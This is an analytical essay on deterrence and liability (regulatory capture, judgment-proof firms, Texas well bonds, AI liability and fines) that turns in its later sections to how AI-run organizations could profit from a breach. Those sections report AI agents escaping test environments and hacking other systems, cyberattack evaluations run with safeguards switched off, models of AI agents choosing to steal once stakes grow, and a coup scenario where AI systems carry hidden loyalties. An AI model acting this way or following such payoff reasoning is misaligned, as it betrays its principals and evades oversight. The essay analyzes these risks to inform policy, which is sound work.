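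Capture is a form of entrenchment because firms can use the influence they gain to keep it. In *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, Hellman and Kaufmann describe a vicious circle in which captor firms block the reforms that would end their advantages. Hellman had earlier called the result a "partial reform equilibrium". A country frees prices and sells state companies, and those who benefit then oppose the competition laws and independent courts that would expose them to rivals.

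### Why capture often does not last

Capturing a regulator rarely gives as secure a hold on power as commanding an army gives a ruler. The government can replace a regulator's leaders, change its mandate or abolish it, as happened to the Civil Aeronautics Board. Moss and Carpenter write in the conclusion to their book that capture is almost always a matter of degree. They suspect that strong capture, where regulation does the public more harm than good, is far less common than weak capture, where it does less good than it could.

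Even a modest chance of reform can make capture much less attractive. Suppose a firm has captured its regulator and earns 5 per period, but each year there is a 10% chance that reformers will regain control and punish it from then on. At δ = 0.9, q* rises from 44% to 84%. If the yearly chance of reform is above about 14%, the firm does better to obey the rules even if an attempt at capture is certain to succeed. But reformers may restore normal regulation without punishing past offences. If the firm then earns 3 per period instead of 1, a 10% yearly chance of reform raises q* only to 58%. Reform therefore deters capture much more if it also brings a penalty for past offences.

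Political competition seems to make reform more likely. Hellman and Kaufmann report that post-communist countries with more frequent changes of government made much more progress toward a market economy. Hellman and colleagues estimate that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties can reduce the extent of the capture economy by 15 to 30 percentage points. Ismail (2025) suggests in a review of the concept that how long capture lasts may also depend on what the captors want from it.

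Rival firms can also restrain each other. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a large company can defeat a small one cheaply because the small one cannot match its spending. If two equally rich companies are in dispute, each can outbid the other, and the price of a favorable ruling rises with the stakes. They mention a view that this helped commercial law develop in Russia in the 1990s, because when both sides could bribe the judge, each also needed a legal argument.

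This protection is weaker when the whole industry wants the same thing. Airlines may fight over who gets a protected route, but they would all like cheaper safety inspections. Carpenter and Moss therefore expect firms to unite more easily behind weaker rules than behind barriers that would help some firms and hurt others.

Having several regulators is a further safeguard. Suppose three independent authorities can each punish a firm, and the firm has a 50% chance of capturing each one. To escape punishment it must capture all three, and its chance of doing so is 12.5%, below the 44% at which a breach becomes worthwhile when δ = 0.9. If a new law gives one authority sole power over the firm, the firm's chance of escaping punishment rises to 50%, and the breach becomes worthwhile. The authorities may not be independent in practice, since one election or lobbying campaign can affect them all.

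In federal countries, such a law may take the form of pre-emption, in which national rules override state or local ones. Carpenter and Moss discuss it as a possible means of corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. There can also be good reasons for pre-emption. A company may find one national standard much cheaper to follow than fifty state ones, and the public loses nothing if the national standard is at least as strict and someone enforces it.

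### AI companies and the fight over state laws

Pre-emption is also the main issue in the American dispute over who should regulate AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that provision. Supporters then tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill. On December 11, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not itself repeal those laws, which only the courts or Congress could override.

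People in the industry have put large sums into elections on both sides of this dispute. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors a single, lighter national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

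None of this establishes capture. The sums show that the donors want to influence policy, which is part of Carpenter and Moss's third standard. Proving capture would also require identifying which AI rules serve the public and showing that policy moved away from them partly because of the spending. The Senate vote is evidence against the simple claim that the industry can buy the law it wants. The executive order moved policy in a direction many AI investors had asked for, but a president may favor light regulation for other reasons, such as competition with China.

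The same caution applies to spending in favor of regulation. Safety rules can protect the public and still burden small developers more than large ones, and Stigler would have looked first at who gained. Such spending does make capture by opponents of regulation more expensive, as long as the two sides want different things. They might want the same thing if lawmakers proposed a rule that raised costs for every AI company.

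## What happens when the gain exceeds any penalty that can be collected?

Even a regulator that nobody has captured can't take more from an offender than the offender has. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out what became the standard rule of deterrence, that a threat of punishment deters a breach if the chance of punishment times the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a trucking firm can save $10,000 by dumping solvent in a ditch, and the police catch one dumper in five. A fine of more than $50,000 will deter the firm. If the police caught only one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $100,000. Under Becker's rule, the state can make up for weak detection by raising the penalty.

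This works only while the penalty can keep rising. If the firm owns just $30,000, a fine of $50,000 and a fine of $5 million both cost it $30,000. Its expected loss is then $6,000, less than it saves by dumping.

*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) distinguishes two ways of escaping the law. A "disappearing defendant" never comes to court, while a judgment-proof one does but can't pay. If victims sue only one offender in four, courts can restore the incentive to avoid harm by awarding four times the harm, but a higher award makes no difference to an offender who already stands to lose everything.

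### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how limited assets affect the care people take. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

Suppose a company with assets of $10 million runs a plant where an accident would do $100 million of harm. A $2 million safety system would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, reducing expected harm from $10 million to $5 million. Society would gain more than the system costs, but the company can't pay more than its $10 million in assets. Its expected payment would fall only from $1 million to $0.5 million, so it doesn't buy the system.

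A richer company would buy the system. Under strict liability, the system is worth buying only if the company has at least $40 million at stake. Under a negligence rule, $20 million is enough, because having the system frees the company from paying.

| Company's assets | Saving from the $2 million system, strict liability | Saving, negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
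| $20 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| $40 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| $100 million | $5 million | $10 million |

Limited assets also affect whether the company runs the plant at all. Without the safety system, it would operate for any profit above $1 million, even though doing so causes $10 million of expected harm. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

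The company also has little reason to insure itself, because nine tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward harm it would never have had to pay for.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, objects that this model counts only the money a company has now and ignores its future profits. If an accident would also cost the owners a business worth another $30 million, they have $40 million at stake and will buy the system. Reputation can therefore make up for weak liability, but only if the owners would lose the business. Many accidents leave customers unharmed and willing to keep buying.

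### When the offender chooses how much harm to do

In Shavell's model, care makes an accident less likely but not less serious. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) found in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* that when care instead reduces the damage, as lifeboats do in a shipwreck, an offender with limited assets takes either full care or none.

Suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 10%, and $2 million of precautions would reduce the harm from $100 million to $20 million. A company with $30 million could pay for the smaller accident in full. With the precautions, it would spend $2 million and expect to pay another $2 million in damages, for a total of $4 million. Without them, it has a 10% chance of losing its $30 million, an expected cost of only $3 million. It therefore does better to take no precautions and go bankrupt if an accident happens. Precautions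 that reduced the harm only to $60 million wouldn't help it, because an accident would still bankrupt it. Only a company with at least $40 million would take the $2 million precautions.

The same reasoning applies to an offender deciding whether to stop. In 1970, George Stigler wrote about "marginal deterrence", the extra penalty that an offender risks by doing something worse. If robbery and murder carry the same sentence, a robber has no legal reason to spare the witness. The law professor Gabriel Weil similarly argues in Noema that once an AI system has done enough damage to bankrupt the company that made it, further damage costs the company nothing.

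Marginal deterrence matters a great deal when the offender seeks lasting power. With the payoffs used earlier (C = 3, P = 1 and E = 10), a general whose coup has just failed can expect only 1 per period, so even a 1% chance of success makes a second attempt worthwhile.

A milder punishment for those who surrender would make a failed coup easier to end. If it left the general with 2 per period, a very patient general would surrender unless a second attempt had more than an 11% chance of success. But it would also make a new coup more attractive, because generals who have not yet rebelled would know that they could surrender on the same terms. A very patient general would stay loyal only if a coup had at most a 12.5% chance of success, down from 22%.

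### Arranging to own very little

So far the offender's assets have been a matter of luck, but many firms reduce them on purpose. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes New York taxi owners in the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents rose by 41%. Most cabs carried minimal insurance. The valuable asset was the medallion, a license worth about $275,000, and owners often borrowed so heavily against it that victims could recover little. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each.

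Che and Spier illustrate the borrowing with an example. An owner buys a $300 medallion with borrowed money and will earn $200 in cash. There is a 10% chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the victim can collect only the $200. If the victim has first claim, the victim collects $500, and the lender charges the owner about 11% interest to cover the risk. Giving the lender first claim makes the owner $30 better off on average, all at the victim's expense. The owner can also borrow against the $200 and spend or hide the money, leaving the victim with nothing.

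Large companies can keep the profitable part of a business and leave the dangerous part to a poorer firm. After an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French company Elf Aquitaine decided to give up ownership of its oil before ships carried it to American refineries. Che and Spier cite an estimate that this kind of outsourcing increased the number of small American corporations by 20% between 1967 and 1980. But another study they cite found that the oil industry responded to greater liability by bringing more operations in-house.

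### When the gain can be taken back

According to a footnote in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), an offender's gain adds to what a court can collect if it is in money and still available. A thief who steals $100 million has that money to hand over, while the plant's owner gained only the $2 million it saved on safety before the accident.

If the thief is certain to be caught, taking back the money removes the gain, however large. The limit on the penalty then matters only if the thief has spent the money, hidden it or put it under the protection of someone powerful, such as a government that refuses to extradite or a judge the thief has corrupted. Suppose the thief steals $100 million and has $10 million in savings. If the court takes the savings but can recover only $80 million of the stolen money, the thief loses $90 million and still comes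 out $10 million ahead.

If detection is uncertain, the thief's other assets matter even when the court can recover everything. Let G be the gain, A the thief's other assets and p the chance of being caught. The thief keeps G with probability 1 − p and loses A with probability p, so the penalty deters the theft only if

p ≥ G/(G + A)

With A = $10 million, the chance of being caught must be at least 50% to deter a theft of $10 million, 91% for $100 million and 99% for $1 billion. Prison adds to the penalty, but these figures show why recovering the money gives less and less protection as thefts grow.

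Power is the hardest gain to take back, because the offender can use it to resist, as a general can after a successful coup.

Regulation can get around Shavell's problem because it requires smaller fines, as in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. The company with $10 million can't pay for a $100 million accident, but it could pay a $4 million fine for lacking the safety system. With a new technology, however, inspectors may not know in advance which precaution is right.

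### What happened when Texas required bonds

An oil well has to be sealed with cement at the end of its life, when it no longer earns money to pay for the work. If the operator has gone bankrupt, the state is left with an "orphan well". In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all operators to post a bond or similar security. With a bond, an outside firm promises to pay if the operator doesn't, and it charges risky operators more. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this law to measure how much the chance of escaping such costs through bankruptcy had affected the industry.

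Operators had to post a bond when they next renewed their yearly license, starting in March 2002. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil in Texas, had already assigned each operator its renewal month, so Boomhower could compare similar operators in the same month, some with a bond and some not yet required to have one. The requirement raised the share of operators leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. Of the smallest fifth of operators, 28% left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. The bond requirement also reduced oil and gas output by about 5% among the smallest 80% of operators.

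The environmental results were larger. Departing operators left behind 65% fewer orphan wells per lease. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%, and blowouts, in which a well goes out of control, fell by 69%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. Shavell's theory predicts this difference, since large firms already had more to lose.

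The environmental figures come mainly from comparing years before and after the law, so they are less reliable than the figures on exit and output. Boomhower checked some of them against Louisiana, where the law did not apply. Blowouts in Texas still fell by 51% relative to Louisiana, and the effect on exit was slightly larger than in the main estimate. Part of the improvement occurred because the drillers with the worst records left, so these figures do not measure how much more careful the remaining firms became.

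A bond also has to keep up with the cost it covers. *RRC Sunset Review Part III* (McFarland) puts the required bond at $25,000 for an operator with one to ten wells. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that plugging one orphan well cost an average of $55,629 by 2026, so that bond would pay for less than half of one well. In March 2026, Texas had 3,632 orphan wells approved for plugging at public expense, and the estimated bill had reached a record $202 million.

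Large companies can also sell old wells to operators with less to lose. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than those that had not. Some of these sales may be efficient, because small firms can have lower costs and keep old wells producing for longer. But the gap in plugging is what we would expect if other sales are a way to leave the cleanup to someone who will never pay for it.

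### Parent companies and pollution

A company can limit its losses by putting a polluting factory in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent ordinarily doesn't have to pay the subsidiary's debts. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million for sites on the federal priority list. However, only some parents have had to pay for their subsidiaries' sites.

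Until 1998, whether a parent company was liable for a subsidiary's pollution depended partly on where the factory was. Some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it had the ability to control the subsidiary, while others required more direct involvement. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that parents were liable as operators only if they had run the polluting facility themselves. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared factories in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with factories in regions where parents already had it.

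In data covering 6,953 parent companies, Akey and Appel found that factories whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. They compared factories with the same parent and factories using the same chemicals, so differences between companies or industries are less likely to explain the result. The factories cut back by 15% to 17% on changes to equipment and processes that reduce pollution, and they did not produce more. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, where a parent's protection matters most.

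An increase of 5% to 9% is fairly small. Most of these factories still had to deal with inspections, permits and neighbors, and most subsidiaries could pay ordinary claims. The Texas effects were much larger, perhaps because many of the operators there were tiny firms for which bankruptcy was a realistic plan. Texas made it harder to escape liability and *Bestfoods* made it easier, but in both cases firms took more care when they had more to lose.

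### Putting more at stake

The simplest remedy is to let only companies with enough assets take part. A minimum of $40 million would ensure that every plant in the earlier example had the safety system. But it would exclude a company with $10 million whose plant brought benefits of $12 million, more than the harm it could be expected to cause. Shavell shows that, because a minimum excludes companies like this, the best one is always lower than the full harm. A 2003 bill analysis by the Texas House Research Organization records a similar complaint from the bill's supporters, who argued that many small Texas producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price.

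Compulsory insurance lets a small company take part if it can pay the premium. If the insurer charged exactly the expected harm, full cover for the plant would cost $10 million without the safety system and $5 million with it. Spending $2 million on the system would then save the company $5 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can check that the system is installed and working. If it can't, the premium is the same with or without the system, and insurance removes even the $0.5 million incentive to take care that the company had before. Shavell finds that a minimum-asset rule can be better in that case.

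A third remedy is to make owners or lenders pay. Akey and Appel's results suggest that the threat of liability had led parent companies to spend more on controlling pollution. *Apex Oil*, a 2008 court decision, exposed lenders to losses by making some cleanup duties survive bankruptcy, which left less money for creditors. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), firms affected by the decision paid more to borrow and polluted less.

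Che and Spier warn that making lenders pay for the rest of the victim's harm could make borrowers less careful. In their example, a taxi owner's lender would then charge 30% interest, leaving the owner with only $111 to lose in an accident instead of $200. An owner who could cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, at a personal cost of $18, would no longer do so. Che and Spier would instead let lenders be repaid before victims only up to a fixed amount, here the $300 price of the medallion. But the lender in their example can't influence how the owner drives, while the *Apex Oil* results suggest that lenders sometimes can and do influence borrowers.

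Criminal law can punish people who can't pay a fine, because it can send them to prison. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came from companies whose executives' pay rewarded taking risks, which is a reason to aim some penalties at managers personally. But prison is a limited penalty too, because nobody can serve more than one life sentence. Prosecutors also have to prove that a particular person was at fault, and in an AI-run organization there may be no person who made the decision.

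### AI agents that own nothing

An AI agent is the extreme case of Shavell's problem if the law treats it as the offender. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims could be left "pursuing empty remedies against assetless AI defendants" while the companies that profit from the agents escape liability. Current law mostly avoids this by treating an AI system as property. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) explains that the system's parent company is then liable for harm that results from using it as a tool, and that an AI system can't set up a corporation without people to oversee it.

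The difficulty arises when an agent has no owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

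Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time. Software can run in many places at once, so seizing one copy may achieve little. Seizing money would work better, but only if the agent had to hold some. The law could make agents post a bond or carry insurance before they may sign contracts, as Texas did with oil operators.

Another approach is to stop such agents from doing business. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), every registered agent must belong to a legal person. An agent that loses its owner also loses its credentials, and systems that check credentials then refuse to deal with it. This penalty doesn't depend on what the agent owns, and it restrains the agent much as the prospect of losing orders restrains a fishmonger. It fails if the agent can find enough partners who don't check.

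### Harm that no AI company could pay for

The companies that build advanced AI have far more money than a Texas oil operator. Trout asked whether they would be judgment-proof if a court ordered them to pay $20 billion, an amount insurers could feasibly cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly would not be, though several start-ups plausibly would. OpenAI's case depended on whether its investors would put in more money after a disaster.

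Those judgments rest on finances from mid-2025, when OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for the year. By the end of November 2026, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Higher revenue makes it easier to raise money, though revenue is not the same as assets.

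Trout, who works at a company that insures AI, had expected judgment-proofness to be the industry's main problem but came to think the race for market share was more important. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

The worst harms people fear from AI are much larger than $20 billion. If an AI system helped cause a million deaths and each life were valued at $10 million, the harm would be $10 trillion. Suppose a company creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of this each year and could pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is only $5 million a year.

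In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to collect the difference earlier, through punitive damages, which go beyond the harm done, after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for AI companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. If the company in the example had a 10% chance of such an accident each year, a court would have to add about $10 billion to the damages when one occurred. The company could pay that, and it would have a financial reason to reduce the risk.

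If near misses were less common, with a 1% chance each year, the court would have to add $100 billion, twice what the company could pay. So the company's ability to pay again limits the penalty when a catastrophe is unlikely to give much warning. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with risks of this kind. He also concedes, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large one. He proposes setting the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Courts would then need good estimates of how much preventing those accidents reduces that risk, and of how likely a catastrophe is, before one has ever happened.

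Weil would also require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). The two proposals may conflict. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that limiting punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, and that scholars disagree about whether this would do more good than harm. It also describes ways to raise more money for victims, such as an insurer owned jointly by the AI companies, or a rule that the rest of the industry pays what a bankrupt member can't. Such a rule would give each company a reason to watch the others, but it would also let the company that caused the harm pass most of the bill to its competitors.

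### Fines based on turnover

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined at most $1.5 billion.

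A company that size could almost certainly pay, so the fine avoids Shavell's problem. But the maximum fine depends on the company's sales rather than on its gain or the harm it did. By Becker's rule, if the Commission had an even chance of detecting and punishing a violation, a fine of $1.5 billion would deter only violations that gain the company less than $750 million. A small company faces a lower maximum, even if its model is just as dangerous.

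The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. If a company made a fifth of its sales there, losing them would cost it $10 billion in revenue, far more than the largest fine, every year the restriction lasted. This sanction resembles reputational restraint because it takes away future business instead of present assets. It also has the same weakness, since it works only while the company needs European customers more than they need its model.

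## How large a gain could an AI-run organization reach through one breach, and is it growing?

A penalty deters a breach only if it outweighs the gain, and so far the size of the gain has been an assumption. For example, a payroll firm might use AI systems to pay the staff of a thousand other companies. How much it could steal depends on how much money its clients let it handle, whether its systems can get past the banks' controls, how fast they can move the money before someone freezes the accounts, and how many people would have to cooperate.

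The tightest of these limits determines how much the firm could gain. Suppose $200 million passes through the firm each month, but the banks hold every transfer above $1 million until an employee confirms it. Faster and more skillful AI would then add little to what the firm could steal, unless it could deceive or replace that employee.

### What people entrust to AI

Even companies that build AI keep people in charge. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. By that measure, Anthropic was not yet run by AI, but Claude's share had risen quickly.

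AI is weaker at deciding what is worth doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An organization that left such choices to today's models would probably choose badly.

People also give AI agents access to their accounts. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) describes agents called Dots, which can send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. Each user may risk only a little, but the same model serves all of them. If an agent with 10 million users could spend $100 from each user's account, it would have access to $1 billion.

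Users will presumably trust an agent with more money once it has a good record, which increases the amount it could steal. But in the standard model of reputation, a good record also restrains the agent, because it has more to lose. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) works out which effect is stronger.

In their model, an AI agent earns a fee on the money it handles, and a better or longer record brings it more business. In each period, it can stay honest or take a share of the money, lose its reputation and start again from a poor position, perhaps under a new name. Each extra dollar of business brings an honest agent a fee in every period, and brings a dishonest one a single gain. If reputations change slowly and the agent has posted no security, the temptation to steal grows with reputation when

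θ > f/(1 − δ)

Here θ is the share the agent can take, f is the fee as a share of the money handled, and δ is the discount factor, as before. The right-hand side is the present value of earning the fee forever.

Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6% and a share of 70% in their main numerical examples. Suppose that starting again costs $500, and ignore whatever the agent earns afterward. At δ = 0.9, the choice is as follows:

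| Money handled per period | Worth of staying honest forever | Worth of stealing once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $600 | $200 | Stay honest |
| $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | Equal |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,500 | Steal |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $69,500 | Steal |

A client who looked only at the agent's record would trust it most when it was most likely to steal. This can reverse if the agent is more patient. At δ = 0.95, the fees on $10,000 are worth $12,000, so the agent stays honest, as it does with any other amount. With these figures, reputation restrains the agent more as it grows if δ is above about 0.91.

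The danger is greatest when an agent holds a lot of money for a small fee. An agent that holds $1 billion of other people's savings and charges 0.1% a year earns $1 million a year. At δ = 0.95, all its future fees are worth $20 million today, so it would gain more by stealing just over 2% of the savings. Human fund managers are in the same position, but they can go to prison and can't easily change their names.

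Gatta and colleagues also consider a stake, money that the agent forfeits if it cheats, much like the bonds that Texas requires of oil operators. In the $10,000 case above, a stake of $2,000 would cut the gain from stealing to $4,500. If tying up the stake cost the agent 3% per period, honesty would be worth $5,400 instead of $6,000, which is still more than theft. But if the stake could earn much more elsewhere, posting it makes honest work less attractive, and they find that an honest agent then puts less effort into the quality of its service.

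A reputation also restrains an agent less if part of it survives the breach. In most of their numerical examples, stealing is worthwhile in more situations when the offender keeps some of its old record than when it has to start again from nothing. Even losing the whole reputation is a weak punishment if the agent can rebuild it quickly.

Gatta and colleagues derive these results from a model and do not test them on real markets. The rule for when temptation grows is exact only if reputations change very slowly. When they change faster, temptation can rise with reputation in some ranges and fall in others. In the model, though, a long record of good conduct is poor evidence of how an agent will behave once the stakes are much larger.

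### What AI can do with access

Hacking is the best-measured way for AI to turn a little access into a lot. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI later found that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a second network that no model had completed before.

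AISI then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

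| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

A real attack would have been harder. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect what the public versions would do, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No security staff were trying to stop the models, and a setup error gave them more starting access than AISI intended. But the safeguards matter less when the organization committing the breach built the model, because it can switch them off.

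An outside test of GPT-6 Astra gave more mixed results. The security company Irregular gave the model challenges that included finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

AI's hacking skill is also growing faster than AISI had thought. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

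METR measures something similar for tasks that are mostly in software. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon of public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours in November 2026, and that it is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

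The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR misjudged how long people need for the tasks by as much as people differ from one another. That would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

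Ordinary office work seems much harder for AI than METR's test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on those tasks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's. Breaking into a network is closer to METR's tasks, because the attacker can check at once whether a step worked. Planning a seizure of power would involve more of the judgment that models still lack.

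A breach could be worth attempting at a success rate too low for ordinary work such as accounting. With the payoffs used earlier (C = 3, P = 1 and E = 10), even a very patient player does better to breach if the chance of entrenchment is above 22%. But seizing power would take many steps. If it took ten, and each worked half the time, the whole plan would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step its chance would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%. A fairly small improvement in reliability could therefore raise the plan's chance of success above the 22% threshold.

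### How fast AI acts before others respond

At its median speed, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish an attack on a similar real network by 9:30 on Saturday morning if it started at 6:00 on Friday evening. The slower GPT-6 Astra would finish on Sunday afternoon, before most of the staff returned to work. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Acting faster increases the gain from a breach only if the response doesn't speed up as much. Suppose a thief moves $100 million an hour and the banks take six hours to freeze the accounts. The thief gets $600 million. If AI makes the thief ten times as fast, the loss rises to $6 billion, but if it also makes the banks ten times as fast, the loss is $600 million again.

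AISI's tests did not measure this race, because nobody was responding. AISI notes that its earlier networks did not penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts. A model that had to avoid alerts would presumably work more slowly or give itself away.

AI agents have acted outside the limits their developers set. In December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

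These cases show that a developer's barriers can fail, though not that the agents gained anything lasting. OpenAI could still stop its models, and kept them stopped for 11 days. It now has a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But someone has to notice the problem first, and that may take much longer.

### How many people have to go along

A human conspiracy can fail because one member refuses or talks. Suppose each person whose help a plotter needs has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others:

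| People needed | Chance that all of them go along |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 3 | 86% |

If nothing else could go wrong, a very patient plotter with E = 10 would attempt a plot that needed 29 people but stay loyal if it needed 30. Needing fewer people can therefore make a breach attractive even if the prize stays the same.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could do this for coups, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running. Since any of these people may refuse, power is spread across society. In mature democracies, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too, which helps explain why coups there are rare.

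Davidson and colleagues' next premise is that AI could replace these people. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. They acknowledged in April 2025 that this was far beyond the AI of the time. Progress since then has been fastest in software and hacking, and models that can break into a network still can't do physical jobs such as guarding a building.

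The replacements would also have to obey one person or a small group. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, because there will be pressure to make AI systems follow the law. But a head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and a country at war could rush them into service before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order.

If all of this holds, fewer people are needed to seize power, and it becomes harder to take back, since strikes achieve little once machines do the work. The new ruler could even replace the allies who had helped and stop sharing anything with them. All of this could happen without an AI system that wants power for itself.

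Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup more likely:

- **Singular loyalty.** AI systems in a company, government or army openly obey one leader, who no longer has to win over staff or soldiers.
- **Secret loyalty.** AI systems appear to serve an institution but really serve someone else. The head of an AI company could have its systems build the same hidden loyalty into each new generation, until an army bought one.
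- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better at strategy, hacking or weapons design than anything available to those who might stop them.

Each of these can help bring about the others. In one scenario, the head of a government AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. These systems plant a secret loyalty to him in everything they build, and no outside organization has AI good enough to find it. The army then deploys drones and tanks that he controls.

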